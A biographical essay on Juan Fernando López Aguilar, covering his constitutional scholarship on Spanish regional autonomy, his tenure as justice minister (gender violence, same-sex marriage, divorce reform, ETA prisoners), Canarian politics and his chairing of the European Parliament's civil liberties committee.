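# Juan Fernando López Aguilar: constitutional law professor, Spanish justice minister and chair of the European Parliament's civil liberties committee

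## Law professor and Socialist politician, to 2004

Juan Fernando López Aguilar (born 10 June 1961 in Las Palmas de Gran Canaria) is a Spanish constitutional lawyer and politician. He was Spain's Minister of Justice from 2004 to 2007, then led the Socialists in the Canary Islands, and has been a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) since 2009. He has belonged to the Spanish Socialist Workers' Party (PSOE), Spain's main centre-left party, since 1983. Its MEPs sit with the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) group. The S&D Group's profile page, *LÓPEZ AGUILAR Juan Fernando*, lists him as a member of the civil liberties committee and as the group's coordinator on constitutional affairs.

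The committee's full name is the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). López Aguilar chaired it from 2009 to 2014 and again from 2019 to 2024. The chair presides over meetings and represents the committee, while the rapporteur for a particular file, also an MEP, writes Parliament's position on it and leads the negotiations. López Aguilar sometimes held both roles, so his part in any given law depends on whether he was its rapporteur or only the committee's chair.

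### From Granada to Las Palmas

López Aguilar told The Parliament Magazine in 2021 that he was already earning his living as a cartoonist, portraitist and comic-book artist at 17, when he went to a cartoonists' conference in Granada and stayed in the city until he became a university professor. He took his law degree at the University of Granada and studied political science at the Complutense University in Madrid. He then took a master's in law and diplomacy at the Fletcher School in Massachusetts and a doctorate in law at the University of Bologna. He told the magazine that he chose law and politics out of a passion for "collective affairs". The timing probably helped, since Franco died when López Aguilar was 14 and Spaniards approved their present Constitution in the year he turned 17.

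According to his official CV, he took the chair of constitutional law at the University of Las Palmas de Gran Canaria in 1993 and added a Jean Monnet chair (a teaching post in European integration that the EU co-funds) in 1997. He also signed a 1997 article as a professor at Las Palmas. A profile in The Parliament Magazine says instead that he was a law professor at Granada for 30 years before he became a minister, but he entered the government at 42, so he would have had to start lecturing at 12. In the same profile, he says he stayed in Granada until he became a professor, which fits the CV much better. The magazine may have combined his student years in Granada with his whole academic career.

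His early scholarship dealt with the parliamentary opposition. In a 1988 study, he observed that the Spanish Constitution, like most constitutions with liberal roots, gives the opposition no legal status of its own, so lawyers have to deduce its rights from the general principles of parliamentary government. In practice, this blurs the opposition's rights with those of any member of parliament. The difference matters because the government's deputies also hold the rights given to every member, and they have little reason to use them against their own ministers.

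López Aguilar next worked in government, which overlapped with his academic career. From 1990 to 1993 he advised two Socialist justice ministers, Enrique Múgica and then Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo. He also wrote a book on the place of the justice system in the Constitution, so he knew the ministry from the inside and had studied its legal problems well before he ran it. From 1993 to 1996 he was chief of staff to Jerónimo Saavedra, a fellow Canarian Socialist who was minister for public administration and then for education. The public administration ministry dealt with Spain's regions, which became López Aguilar's main subject as a scholar as soon as he left.

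### Which regional differences count

The Constitution of 1978 set out procedures by which provinces and islands could form autonomous communities, and each community then chose, within limits, which powers to take on. Seventeen had formed by 1983. Article 151 offered wide powers at once but required local votes, including a referendum. The route under Article 143 was easier, but a community that took it had to wait five years before it could widen its powers.

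By the 1990s Spanish politicians were arguing about *hechos diferenciales*, or "differential facts", features supposed to entitle one community to treatment that the others don't get. The phrase was common but rarely defined. López Aguilar set out to build a definition from the constitutional text in a long 1997 article, *Constitución, autonomía y hecho diferencial*. He expanded the argument in a 1998 book, *Estado autonómico y hechos diferenciales*, and then restated it in a short, rather more combative paper.

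López Aguilar (2000), in *Hechos diferenciales y federalismo competitivo*, gave two political reasons why the question had come up so late. The PSOE had governed with absolute majorities for almost 11 years, until 1993. After that, first the PSOE and then the conservative People's Party (PP) needed other parties' votes, and Basque and Catalan nationalists could demand much more in return for theirs. Coalición Canaria, the nationalist coalition in his own islands, then copied them.

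His other reason gets less attention, but he thought it no less important. In February 1992 the government, the PSOE and the PP had agreed to bring the communities on the slower route to autonomy up to the level of those on the faster one. Spaniards call this sort of levelling *café para todos*, or coffee for everyone. The communities that had been ahead then began asking for more than the others had.

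Events soon supported the first of these explanations, but only partly. The PP won an absolute majority in March 2000 and no longer needed nationalist votes. If parliamentary arithmetic had been driving the demands, they should have eased. Instead, the Basque premier, Juan José Ibarretxe, proposed a "free association" between the Basque Country and Spain in 2002. Nationalists may well win more concessions when a government in Madrid needs their votes, but that doesn't seem to explain their aims.

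In 1997 López Aguilar accepted that nobody can understand the growth of the autonomous communities without considering the wish of some populations for distinct treatment, which has a long history in Catalonia and the Basque Country. He considered it perfectly legitimate for parties to organise around that wish. But he argued that the wish, however strong or lasting, is a political fact to which the Constitution attaches no special rights. He also had a practical reason for caution. Parties built on regional difference existed by then in Asturias, Murcia, Cantabria, Madrid and many other places, and all of them could claim special rights if the will to be different were enough.

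He also set aside most of the legal differences among the communities. Only some have a coast, and only some let their premier dissolve the regional parliament. The Basque government complained that Madrid had still not handed over powers listed in the Basque statute of autonomy. These differences can have legal effects, sometimes large ones, but López Aguilar attributed them to geography, to choices the communities made with powers open to all of them, or to incomplete transfers of power.

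What remains has to pass three tests, which López Aguilar put in this form:

- The difference has legal relevance. An economic or social situation is not enough, and neither is a strong nationalist party.
- It has a basis in the Constitution, either directly or by reasonable inference. Regional statutes and ordinary laws may fill in the detail.
- It has protection against unilateral change, whether by the state or by the community, and against any change that lacks the express support of the representatives of the people concerned.

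Mining in Asturias fails the test, as do the fruit and vegetables of Murcia and the "historical debt" that Andalusia claimed from the state. Ceuta and Melilla, the two Spanish cities on the North African coast, have highly unusual arrangements, but they also fail because those arrangements rest on two organic laws of 1995. Organic laws deal with fundamental rights or basic institutions and need an absolute majority in the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of the national parliament, so a later absolute majority could undo the arrangements.

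Four kinds of difference pass. The last column below adds the communities to which the provisions apply.

| Difference | Basis in the Constitution | Communities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second official language | Article 3 | Catalonia, Basque Country, Galicia, Valencia, Balearic Islands, part of Navarre |
| Historic institutions and, for some purposes, separate civil law | First additional provision; Article 149.1.8 | Basque Country and Navarre (institutions); these two with Catalonia, Galicia, Aragon and the Balearic Islands (civil law) |
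| Island government | Article 138.1 | Canary Islands, Balearic Islands |
| Special tax and economic arrangements | First and third additional provisions | Basque Country, Navarre, Canary Islands |

Eight of the seventeen communities appear in the table, but not the eight that a Spanish newspaper reader of the time would have guessed. Andalusia, which had fought hard for full autonomy by the faster route, is missing, while the Canary Islands, which took the slower route, appear twice. This fits López Aguilar's view that the division into first-class and second-class communities was false. He pointed out that only Andalusia really tried to follow Article 151, and that even there the referendum failed in the province of Almería and the process needed some constitutionally "improbable" help to continue. In any case, the faster route gave only a temporary advantage, because any community could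 ask for more powers after five years.

He was equally impatient with the idea that some communities are more historic than others, since everybody has a history and, he argued, people can reinvent it endlessly. The Constitution used history once, to exempt certain territories from part of the procedure for becoming autonomous, and he thought it had no effect beyond that.

Where a difference passes the tests, López Aguilar thought the state could legitimately negotiate with that community alone, and the other communities had no grounds to demand the same. Everything else should be negotiated with all of them together. This result is fairly unfavourable to Catalonia. Its language and civil law qualify, but nothing in the list gives it a tax system like the Basque one. A Catalan nationalist could reasonably object that the definition just preserves what was agreed in 1978, since the Basque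 Country and Navarre have a constitutional clause for their historic rights because somebody negotiated one. López Aguilar's method can identify which communities got a clause, but it is much less useful for deciding which should have got one.

The third test also raises a problem in the case López Aguilar cared about most, the Canary Islands. They are his model example of a difference based entirely on law rather than ancient rights: a constitutional provision, a statute of autonomy, directly elected island councils (the *cabildos*) and two state laws of the early 1990s on taxes and the economy. But the constitutional provision requires only a report from the community, not its consent, before the national parliament changes the islands' tax regime. López Aguilar relied on European law to close the gap, since the Treaty of Amsterdam had written the special position of the EU's outermost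 regions into the founding treaties. That stops a majority in Madrid from abolishing the status by itself, but it doesn't give the Canarians the veto that his test, read strictly, requires.

López Aguilar was blunt about independence, arguing that the existing Constitution had no place for a Spanish "confederation", shared sovereignty or self-determination. In his view, international law developed the principle of self-determination for colonies, whose peoples were under foreign rule and had no democratic rights. He argued that secession from a democratic state rewrites the constitutional contract and so concerns every party to it, relying on the Canadian Supreme Court's August 1998 ruling on Quebec. Article 1.2 of the Spanish Constitution gives sovereignty to the Spanish people as a whole, and they would have to amend the Constitution before any part of Spain could secede. The argument is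 sound as a reading of Spanish law. However, the Canadian judges also held that a clear vote for secession would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate, and he did not use that part of the ruling.

López Aguilar considered financing by far the most important problem in the system, ahead of the hotly debated issue of nationalism. The autonomous communities spent a great deal but were responsible for raising rather little of it. Governments of both parties had tried to correct this through agreements in 1993 and 1996, and every resulting law went before the Constitutional Court. He was also disappointed with the Senate, the upper house, which he considered a chamber of the territories in name only.

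### Into Congress

López Aguilar, who had written about parliament, became a deputy for Las Palmas in 2000, according to his CV. Some biographies say he entered parliament in 1996, but the later date is more likely. ARN Culture Pride's *Juan F. López Aguilar*, a short biographical page, lists him as a deputy from the seventh legislature, which opened in 2000. His 1997 article also gives only his university title, though this is weak evidence because a deputy could still sign as a professor.

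He joined the PSOE's national leadership in the same year, when José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero took over the party, and he spoke for the Socialist deputies on home affairs. The PP could pass laws without Socialist votes, and he would have known from his 1988 study how little the Constitution offered the opposition in return. The PSOE won the March 2004 election without an absolute majority, and Zapatero made him Minister of Justice in a government that, as he later told The Parliament Magazine, had to negotiate compromises every day.

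## Minister of Justice and Canary Islands Socialist leader, 2004 to 2009

The PSOE won 164 of the 350 seats in the Congress of Deputies in March 2004, 12 short of an absolute majority. An ordinary law needs only more votes for than against, so the Government could sometimes pass one with the help of abstentions, but an organic law needs 176 votes in favour of the final text. The Catalan republicans (8 seats) and the alliance around United Left (5) gave Zapatero 177 votes. That left almost no room for absences, so ministers also sought the support of the Basque, Galician and Canarian nationalists, bill by bill.

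López Aguilar told The Parliament Magazine that Justice was "by far the most hostile Ministry for a socialist government" because the institution was so resistant to change. Some evidence supports this, though a former minister has an interest in saying it. The General Council of the Judiciary, which appoints senior judges and gives opinions on bills, still had the conservative majority it had acquired under the PP, and it criticised both the gender violence bill and same-sex marriage. In December 2004 parliament raised the majority the Council needed for senior appointments to three-fifths, so its conservative members could no longer fill those posts alone.

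The PP opposed that change too, but it was often alone in Congress. *Contextualización socio-política*, a chronology of Spanish and Basque politics in these years, describes the party as isolated in the agreements on justice reform. The resistance López Aguilar had in mind came mostly from the judiciary, and he had fewer ways to bargain with judges than with deputies.

### Gender violence

Congress unanimously approved Organic Law 1/2004, on protection against gender violence, in December 2004. The Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs, under Jesús Caldera, led the bill and handled its social measures, such as benefits and job protection for women who had to move or stop working. López Aguilar's ministry was responsible for the criminal penalties and for the new Courts for Violence against Women, which opened in June 2005 and could hear an assault case together with the couple's divorce or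 custody case. His ministry also had to account for the courts' performance, and his secretary of state, Luis López Guerra, attended a meeting of the Congress's justice committee in February 2006 that had a review of the courts on its agenda (Congreso de los Diputados, 2006).

The argument was about the law's different penalties for men and women. Article 153.1 of the penal code covers minor assaults, including a blow that leaves no injury. Under the new law, a man who hits his wife, girlfriend or former partner faces six months to a year in prison, while a woman who hits her husband faces three months to a year. Judges can order community service in either case. The gap is wider for minor threats, which became a crime when a man made them to a female partner but often remained a misdemeanour otherwise.

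Chano Regaña, in *La constitucionalidad de la diferencia punitiva por razón del sexo*, asks whether a person's sex can justify a different punishment. A criminal court in Murcia thought it probably could not and referred Article 153.1 to the Constitutional Court, citing equality, dignity and the presumption of innocence.

The Tribunal Constitucional (2008) upheld the article on 14 May 2008, by seven votes to five. The majority denied that the law punished men more because they were men. In its view, parliament could reasonably conclude that a man's violence against his partner does more harm, because it belongs to a long pattern of inequality that adds to the victim's fear and diminishes her freedom and dignity. The judges considered protecting women from that violence a legitimate aim, and raising the minimum sentence by three months a proportionate way to pursue it. They also noted that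 the heavier penalty applies to anyone who attacks an especially vulnerable person living in the same home, and that judges can reduce the sentence depending on the circumstances. As for the presumption of innocence, the prosecution still has to prove the assault, and each man answers only for his own actions.

The Constitutional Court's *Sentencia 76/2008, de 3 de julio de 2008* decided 21 more challenges to the same provision, again with dissents. In 2009 the Court also upheld the rule on threats.

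Many criminal lawyers remained unconvinced. *La legitimación constitucional de un Derecho penal sui generis del enemigo* (2008), a commentary from the University of Seville, objects that the law presumes a man's violence against his partner to be more serious and does not let a defendant show that his own case was different. *Igualdad y violencia de género* (2009) is more sympathetic. It accepts that the offence can be more serious, but proposes applying Article 153.1 only when it is.

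That reading would have answered much of the objection, since the Court's justification depended on the social meaning of the violence, which a mutual scuffle may lack. But in December 2018 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not prove any intention to dominate the woman. The provision is constitutional, but the Seville criticism still has some force in marginal cases.

### Marriage and divorce

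The bill legalising same-sex marriage came from his ministry. Law 13/2005 added a sentence to Article 44 of the Civil Code giving marriage the same requirements and effects whether the spouses are of the same sex or not. It also replaced "husband" and "wife" with "spouses" in other articles. Because the law extended existing marriage to same-sex couples rather than creating a separate institution, they also gained the right to adopt jointly.

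Congress passed the same-sex marriage bill in April 2005 by 183 votes to 136, with six abstentions. The Senate, where the PP was the largest party, vetoed it in June. Congress can lift a Senate veto immediately only by an absolute majority, and otherwise has to wait two months. It lifted the veto on 30 June by 187 votes to 147, with four abstentions, and Spain became the third country to let same-sex couples marry, after the Netherlands and Belgium.

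The main legal objection was based on Article 32 of the Constitution, which gives "man and woman" the right to marry with full legal equality. Opponents took this to mean a man and a woman marrying each other, and the PP proposed civil unions instead of marriage for same-sex couples. The Government answered that the article grants the right to men and to women without specifying whom they may marry. It also thought a separate status, even with identical rights, would keep same-sex couples apart from everyone else.

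PP deputies challenged the same-sex marriage law in the Constitutional Court in September 2005, and the Court upheld it by eight votes to three on 6 November 2012. The majority borrowed from Canadian case law the idea of a constitution as a "living tree", whose meaning can grow with society. It looked at foreign legislation and Spanish opinion surveys and concluded that people would still recognise the institution as marriage. It also found that the law took nothing away from heterosexual couples. On adoption, the Court replied that judges assess each child's interests case by case, and that the adoptive parents' sexual orientation doesn't decide the outcome either way.

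The ruling's use of surveys is awkward because it seems to make the meaning of a constitutional right depend on how popular it is. Manuel Aragón, a judge in the majority, agreed with the result but objected to the "living tree" reasoning. The ruling was also narrower than its reputation suggests, since it established that parliament may open marriage to same-sex couples, not that the Constitution requires it. The PP was back in government by then and did not change the law.

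The Justice Ministry also produced the divorce reform, Law 15/2005, which went through parliament that same summer. Under the 1981 rules, most couples first had to separate, and then show that they had lived apart for long enough or prove some other ground. The new law let either spouse apply for divorce three months after the wedding without giving a reason, and removed the wait if the applicant or the children were in danger. López Aguilar described it to The Parliament Magazine as express divorce "by mutual consent", which understates the reform. It made a larger difference to spouses whose partners refused, since divorce had always been easier for couples who agreed.

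Opponents said that this made marriage easier to leave than many ordinary contracts. The Government replied that a marriage depends on continuing consent, and that making couples go through two sets of proceedings only prolonged their quarrels and added to their legal bills.

The figures support the opponents less than they first appear to. According to the National Statistics Institute, divorces rose from about 73,000 in 2005 to 127,000 in 2006, but legal separations fell from 64,000 to under 19,000. The total number of couples ending or suspending their marriages in court rose by around 6.5%. Most of the increase in divorces probably came from couples who would otherwise have legally separated first.

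The same law introduced rules on joint custody. If just one parent asked for it, a judge could grant it only in exceptional cases and with a favourable report from the public prosecutor. In October 2012 the Constitutional Court struck out the word "favourable", ruling that it gave prosecutors a veto over a decision that belongs to judges.

### The penal code

López Aguilar's changes to the penal code were fairly modest, apart from those in the gender violence law. The most disputed was Organic Law 2/2005, by which the Socialists, over the PP's opposition, repealed the crime of calling a referendum without authority. The PP government had created the offence in late 2003, while Ibarretxe's plan for the Basque Country was under discussion. It applied to officials and carried three to five years in prison.

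The PP argued that the repeal removed a defence against secession just when the state might need one. The Government considered prison disproportionate, since the courts could already annul an unlawful referendum. The repeal was compatible with López Aguilar's academic writing against self-determination, because an act can be void without being a crime. Critics raised the objection again in 2017, when the Catalan government held a referendum that the Constitutional Court had suspended and prosecutors had to rely on other offences, including sedition and disobedience.

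A second organic law, in October 2005, toughened the penalties for careless handling of explosives. The men who bombed Madrid's commuter trains in March 2004 had used dynamite from a mine in Asturias, which was a strong argument for the change.

His ministry also drafted a much broader revision, which would have made companies criminally liable. It reached Congress around the time he left and lapsed with the 2008 election. Parliament adopted much of its content in 2010, under one of his successors.

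### Further charges against ETA prisoners

ETA, the armed Basque separatist group, had killed more than 800 people by the time López Aguilar took office, and some of its deadliest members were nearing release. Iñaki de Juana Chaos had taken part in attacks that killed 25 people and had been sentenced to well over 2,000 years in prison. García del Blanco (2007) explains in *Delitos de terrorismo, cumplimiento de pena y separación de poderes* that he would serve about 18 because the 1973 penal code applied to his crimes. It capped time in prison at 30 years and let prisoners earn reductions almost automatically for good conduct, with more for work or other efforts. De Juana had accumulated a provisional 4,350 days of reductions. A 2003 law had raised the maximum for serious terrorism to 40 years, but parliament could not apply a heavier penalty to crimes from the 1980s.

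In October 2004 the Audiencia Nacional, the court in Madrid that tries terrorism cases, delayed the release of the ETA prisoner Iñaki de Juana Chaos by questioning some of the reductions to his sentence. In December he published two hostile articles in the Basque newspaper *Gara*, one of which named prison officials. A judge charged him in January 2005 with membership of ETA and making terrorist threats, and kept him in custody. Another judge, Santiago Pedraz, shelved the case that June because he thought the articles expressed support for a wider Basque movement, not for ETA, and saw no proof of threats.

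According to Statewatch's *Spain/Euskadi*, López Aguilar responded to that decision by saying that De Juana and prisoners like him "must not be released prematurely under any concept". There was also a public outcry, and Expatica's *Notorious ETA killer to face article charges* (2005) reports that a new attempt to prosecute De Juana over the articles was under way by August. The Audiencia Nacional ordered a trial.

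The argument widened in 2006, when López Aguilar spoke of bringing further charges against convicted ETA members who were due to leave prison. Henri Parot, another mass killer, could have been out by 2009. Expatica's *As truce rumours fade, no early release for ETA killer* (2006) reports that in February a judge charged him with membership of an armed group and incitement to terrorism. A few days later the Supreme Court also ruled that reductions came off each sentence in turn, not off the 30-year maximum, so a prisoner with centuries to serve would normally stay the full 30 years.

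Critics objected that a prosecution should start from evidence of a crime, while the minister seemed to be starting from a release date. García del Blanco is scathing about politicians' interventions, although she criticises the victims' associations that pressed for action less than the state bodies that might give way to them. Basque nationalists said more bluntly that Madrid was inventing charges to keep political opponents locked up.

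According to García del Blanco, López Aguilar had justified opposing De Juana's release by citing the laws of 2003 and the new central court for supervising terrorist prisoners, which existed "precisely to avoid this kind of injustice". This is understandable as an expression of public feeling, but it is a weak legal argument because the longer maximum sentence didn't apply to De Juana's old crimes. A stronger argument would have been that prisoners can commit new offences like anyone else, and that a minister can't convict anybody. In Spain the Government appoints the attorney general and can ask him to act, but judges decide whether a case goes ahead, as Pedraz had done when he shelved this one.

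In May 2005, Congress voted by 192 to 142 to allow talks with ETA if it clearly intended to give up violence, with only the PP against. ETA declared a ceasefire in March 2006 and broke it in December with a bomb at Madrid airport that killed two people. Throughout, the PP accused the Government of making concessions, and a justice minister who seemed relaxed about De Juana's release would have made that accusation more convincing.

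The courts took a milder view of the articles than the prosecution had. The Audiencia Nacional sentenced De Juana to more than 12 years in November 2006, but the Supreme Court cut this to three in February 2007, and he left prison in August 2008. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Spain could not apply the new way of counting retroactively, and dozens of ETA prisoners went free. The Supreme Court, not the minister, had created that doctrine, but the ruling confirmed the principle his critics had been defending.

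### First place in the islands

In autumn 2006 the Canarian Socialists chose López Aguilar as their candidate for president of the Canary Islands, and on 12 February 2007 Mariano Fernández Bermejo replaced him as justice minister. Coalición Canaria (CC), whose demands López Aguilar had analysed as a scholar, had held the presidency since 1993. The regional election took place on 27 May 2007.

| Party | Share of the vote | Seats (of 60) | Change |
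| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSOE | 34.5% | 26 | +9 |
| CC and allies | 24.1% | 19 | −4 |
| PP | 24.0% | 15 | −2 |
| Nueva Canarias | 5.4% | 0 | new |

*Las elecciones autonómicas de mayo 2007* attributes the Socialists' optimism before the vote partly to their new candidate. He very likely helped, but a poll in spring 2006, months before his selection, had already given the party 23 to 25 seats. The party's 34.5% was also the same share it had won in the islands at the 2004 general election. His achievement may have been keeping voters who had usually drifted away from the Socialists in regional elections.

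He was five seats short of the 31 he needed. Nueva Canarias, a left-leaning nationalist party that also wanted a change of government, had won over 50,000 votes but fell just below the 6% it needed across the islands to win seats, so his only possible partners were CC and the PP. Two days after the vote, La Voz de Lanzarote's *López Aguilar is convinced that he will be president* (2007) reported that he claimed "a mandate for change" and asked both parties not to ignore the election result. He wanted an agreement with CC, but on his own terms. In La Voz de Lanzarote's *López Aguilar says that we will only talk with CC*, he denied trying to win over individual CC deputies and promised that all contacts would go through the party's leader, Paulino Rivero.

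The PP offered to make Rivero president although his party had come a distant second, whereas the Socialists wanted the post themselves. According to La Voz de Lanzarote's *Rajoy and Soria sign in Madrid the agreement* (2007), Rivero signed the pact on 4 July in the Congress building in Madrid with the PP's national leader, Mariano Rajoy, and its Canarian leader, José Manuel Soria. He insisted that CC could still reach agreements with the PSOE, but he also accused Zapatero of blackmailing the islands over the reform of their statute of autonomy. On 11 July the regional parliament elected him president by 34 votes to 26.

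López Aguilar had good reason to be disappointed, but his claim to a mandate was weaker than he suggested. CC and the PP had lost ground but still won 48% of the vote between them, against the Socialists' 34.5%. In a parliamentary system, the largest party has the first claim to try to form a government, but it has no right to govern.

### Opposition leader and European candidate

He took his seat in the regional parliament, led the Socialist opposition there and became secretary-general of the Canarian party. The first big subject was the islands' statute of autonomy. *Canarias*, a review of the islands' politics in 2007, describes how a proposed new text stalled in the constitutional committee of Congress. The PSOE disagreed with CC and the PP over it, and the election result had deepened the quarrel. The new regional government had the text withdrawn and promised another after the general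 election. López Aguilar, who had spent years defining the islands' constitutional status, spoke for the Socialist group in the debate recorded by the Parlamento de Canarias.

López Aguilar did not stay in the Canarian parliament long. He won back a seat in Congress for Las Palmas at the general election of March 2008. He was still in the regional parliament later that month to answer Rivero in its general debate on the state of the islands (Parlamento de Canarias, 2008). He then returned to Madrid but remained leader of the regional party, which was awkward because he had run for president of the islands less than a year before.

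The PSOE soon chose López Aguilar to head its list for the European election of 7 June 2009. The PP's leading candidate, Jaime Mayor Oreja, was a former interior minister, so both men could argue about justice and terrorism from experience. Spain was in a severe recession, with unemployment approaching 18%. The PP won 23 seats and the PSOE 21. López Aguilar, who had earlier won the regional election, lost this national contest but still gained a seat, and he gave up his place in Congress for the European Parliament.

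## Member of the European Parliament and twice chair of its civil liberties committee, 2009 to 2024

The PP beat the Socialists by about 528,000 votes in June 2009, 42.1% to 38.8%. The official results in the Junta Electoral Central's *Acuerdo de 23 de junio de 2009* (2009) also show that López Aguilar's list lost both Canarian provinces. In Las Palmas, his own province, it won 117,719 votes to the PP's 138,815. He had come first in the islands' regional election two years earlier.

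The defeat did him little harm in Brussels. The civil liberties committee (LIBE) elected him chair on his arrival in July 2009, and he held the post until June 2014, apart from a few days in January 2012 when Parliament renewed its committees at mid-term. Claude Moraes, a British Labour MEP, chaired LIBE for the next five years. López Aguilar returned as chair in July 2019 and stayed until 23 July 2024, when the committee elected Javier Zarzalejos of the PP by acclamation, according to Agence Europe's *Spain's Javier Zarzalejos succeeds his compatriot Juan Fernando López Aguilar*.

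The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Review of the 9th Legislature of the European Parliament* (2024) notes that the distribution of committee chairs follows the balance between political groups and the weight of each country within them. López Aguilar owed his two terms as chair partly to the size of the PSOE's delegation, which was one of the largest in the S&D group in 2009 and the largest in 2019. As a former justice minister, he was also an obvious choice for the civil liberties committee.

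Between his two terms he remained an MEP. Parliament's records place him outside the S&D group from 15 April to 21 July 2015.

### What the Lisbon Treaty changed

When López Aguilar first became committee chair, national governments made most EU law on policing and criminal justice by unanimity in the Council. They had to consult Parliament but could ignore its opinion. MEPs already had an equal say over most asylum and border measures.

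The Lisbon Treaty came into force on 1 December 2009. It extended the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text, to "the vast majority" of justice and home affairs law (Peers, 2014, *EU Justice and Home affairs legislation under the 2009-14 term*). It also gave Parliament a veto over most international agreements in the field and made the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights legally binding. Governments still had to agree unanimously on a few sensitive matters, including cross-border family law.

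LIBE discussed the Lisbon Treaty on 5 October 2009, three days after Irish voters had approved it in a second referendum. *Grotere rol Europees Parlement bij mensenrechten door Verdrag van Lissabon*, an account of the meeting, reports that López Aguilar predicted a more credible Union with simpler institutions and more majority voting. The Swedish presidency promised to hold back talks on airline passenger records until Parliament had its new powers. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, wanted the same delay for an agreement on bank data with the United States, but the Council signed that agreement the day before the treaty took effect.

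The chair can do less with these powers than the title suggests, because the political groups' coordinators share out the files and he doesn't choose who writes the texts. He does preside over Parliament's team in trilogues, the closed negotiations with the Council and the Commission, and he can object persistently when ministers try to bypass Parliament.

In June 2012 the Council changed the legal basis of a law on monitoring the passport-free Schengen area, so that it would only have to consult MEPs. Parliament suspended cooperation on five other justice and home affairs files, and ministers eventually agreed to take its views into account. López Aguilar spoke publicly for the civil liberties committee during the dispute, but the leaders of the political groups decided to suspend cooperation.

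### Bank data and data protection

The agreement on bank data was the first serious test of the new veto. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury had begun searching records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. The Treasury could demand the records because SWIFT kept a copy in the United States. When SWIFT moved its European records to servers in Europe, the US government needed the EU's permission to keep searching them.

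Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, the Dutch liberal rapporteur, recommended rejecting the agreement. She objected that SWIFT would hand over data in bulk and that Europeans would have few ways to challenge misuse. On 11 February 2010 Parliament rejected it by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions, despite heavy lobbying by the US government.

A second agreement passed in July, by 484 votes to 109. It required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request, and it put an EU overseer in Washington. This was an improvement, but a smaller one than it appeared. In 2011 Europol's own data protection supervisors found that the written requests were too vague to check properly. López Aguilar chaired the committee during both votes, and the recommendations came from the rapporteurs, first Hennis-Plasschaert and then Alexander Alvaro.

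The same goes for the General Data Protection Regulation, which the Commission proposed in January 2012. Albrecht, its rapporteur, had to work through almost 4,000 amendments. Parliament adopted its position in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, and the final law followed in 2016, after López Aguilar had left the chair. LIBE also investigated the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. López Aguilar chaired the meeting in February 2014 that approved the resulting report by 33 votes to 7, with 17 abstentions, but the Council of the EU's *Summary of the meeting of the Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs* (2014) calls it the Moraes report, after its rapporteur.

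López Aguilar wrote Parliament's review of the Stockholm Programme, the EU's five-year plan for justice and home affairs, with Luigi Berlinguer and Carlo Casini. The summary in the European Parliament's *Mid-term review of the Stockholm Programme* (2014) includes a call to remove national opt-outs. This was ambitious because Britain, Ireland and Denmark had opt-outs by treaty, and Britain was about to leave roughly 130 older police and justice measures before rejoining 35.

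Carrera and Hernanz, who studied the period up to mid-2013, concluded that Parliament had become an active co-owner of EU policy in this field, but also saw new problems in how it exercised democratic control. López Aguilar's first term was part of that change, though the best-known decisions were mostly other people's work.

### The Article 7 report on Poland

In his second term he was rapporteur on several major files. The first concerned Poland, where the conservative Law and Justice party (PiS) had governed since 2015. PiS had put its own choices on the Constitutional Tribunal, let parliament pick most members of the council that nominates judges, and created a chamber in the Supreme Court to discipline judges.

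The Commission responded in December 2017 by opening the Article 7 procedure, which the EU treaties provide for member states that endanger the Union's founding values. It has separate stages:

- The Council can find a "clear risk of a serious breach" with a four-fifths majority and Parliament's consent. In 2020 that meant 21 of the other 26 governments.
- The European Council, made up of national leaders, can find that a serious and persistent breach exists. This needs unanimity, leaving out the country concerned, and again Parliament's consent.
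- The Council can then suspend some of the country's rights, including its vote, by a qualified majority.

Ministers heard Poland three times in 2018 and then stopped pursuing the matter. Hungary could also be expected to block the second stage, which required unanimity, because it faced a procedure of its own. López Aguilar told The Parliament Magazine in 2021 that people wrongly thought Article 7 required unanimity, because the Council could identify a serious violation by qualified majority. He was right that ministers could act without unanimity, but they could only find a risk of a violation, and that took a four-fifths majority, which is harder to assemble than a qualified majority.

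López Aguilar took over a report on Poland that Moraes had begun before the 2019 election. It was a non-binding interim report, meant to get the Council to act again and to widen the case. The draft he presented in May 2020 already asked ministers to look beyond the courts, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament Civil Liberties Committee chairman calls on EU Council* reports.

The final resolution dealt with elections, the judiciary and fundamental rights. MEPs criticised PiS for rushing major laws through parliament and changing electoral rules during the pandemic. They also objected to the mass arrest of 48 LGBTI activists that August, proposals to criminalise sex education for minors, and attempts to restrict abortion. They asked the Commission to use faster infringement proceedings, interim court orders and its powers over the budget. The European Parliament's *Determination of a clear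 risk of a serious breach by Poland* based the finding of risk on all these facts "taken together".

LIBE approved the report on 16 July 2020 by 52 votes to 15. Two days before the plenary vote, López Aguilar told the Council and the Commission, "Enough talk, we have to act now!", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on Commission and EU Council to react to abuses*. Parliament adopted the resolution on 17 September by 513 votes to 148, with 33 abstentions.

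Polish conservatives saw the report as an attempt to govern Poland from Brussels. An openly partisan article in kurier.plus argues that abortion and marriage lie outside the EU's powers and that MEPs should not have brought them into a case about the rule of law. It objects that almost all the guests at the May 2020 hearings came from liberal or left-wing organisations. It also questions the rapporteur's impartiality because he had published an article in 2016 linking the erosion of democracy in the EU to its enlargement into the former Eastern bloc.

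In the European Parliament's *Rule of law in Poland* (2020), López Aguilar responded to the broader charge of double standards. He said that only Hungary was comparable to Poland, and that no other government faced four infringement procedures for ignoring the EU's Court of Justice.

He had the better case on the legal point. Article 7 protects the values in Article 2 of the EU treaty, including democracy and human rights, and isn't limited to subjects on which the EU can legislate. The idea that courts and abortion were separate questions was also weakened in October 2020, when the Constitutional Tribunal, which PiS had remade, struck down the legal ground used for most abortions in Polish hospitals. The complaint about the hearings is harder to dismiss, because a rapporteur who wants to persuade hesitant governments has good reason to invite more people from the other side, even when the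 evidence is strong.

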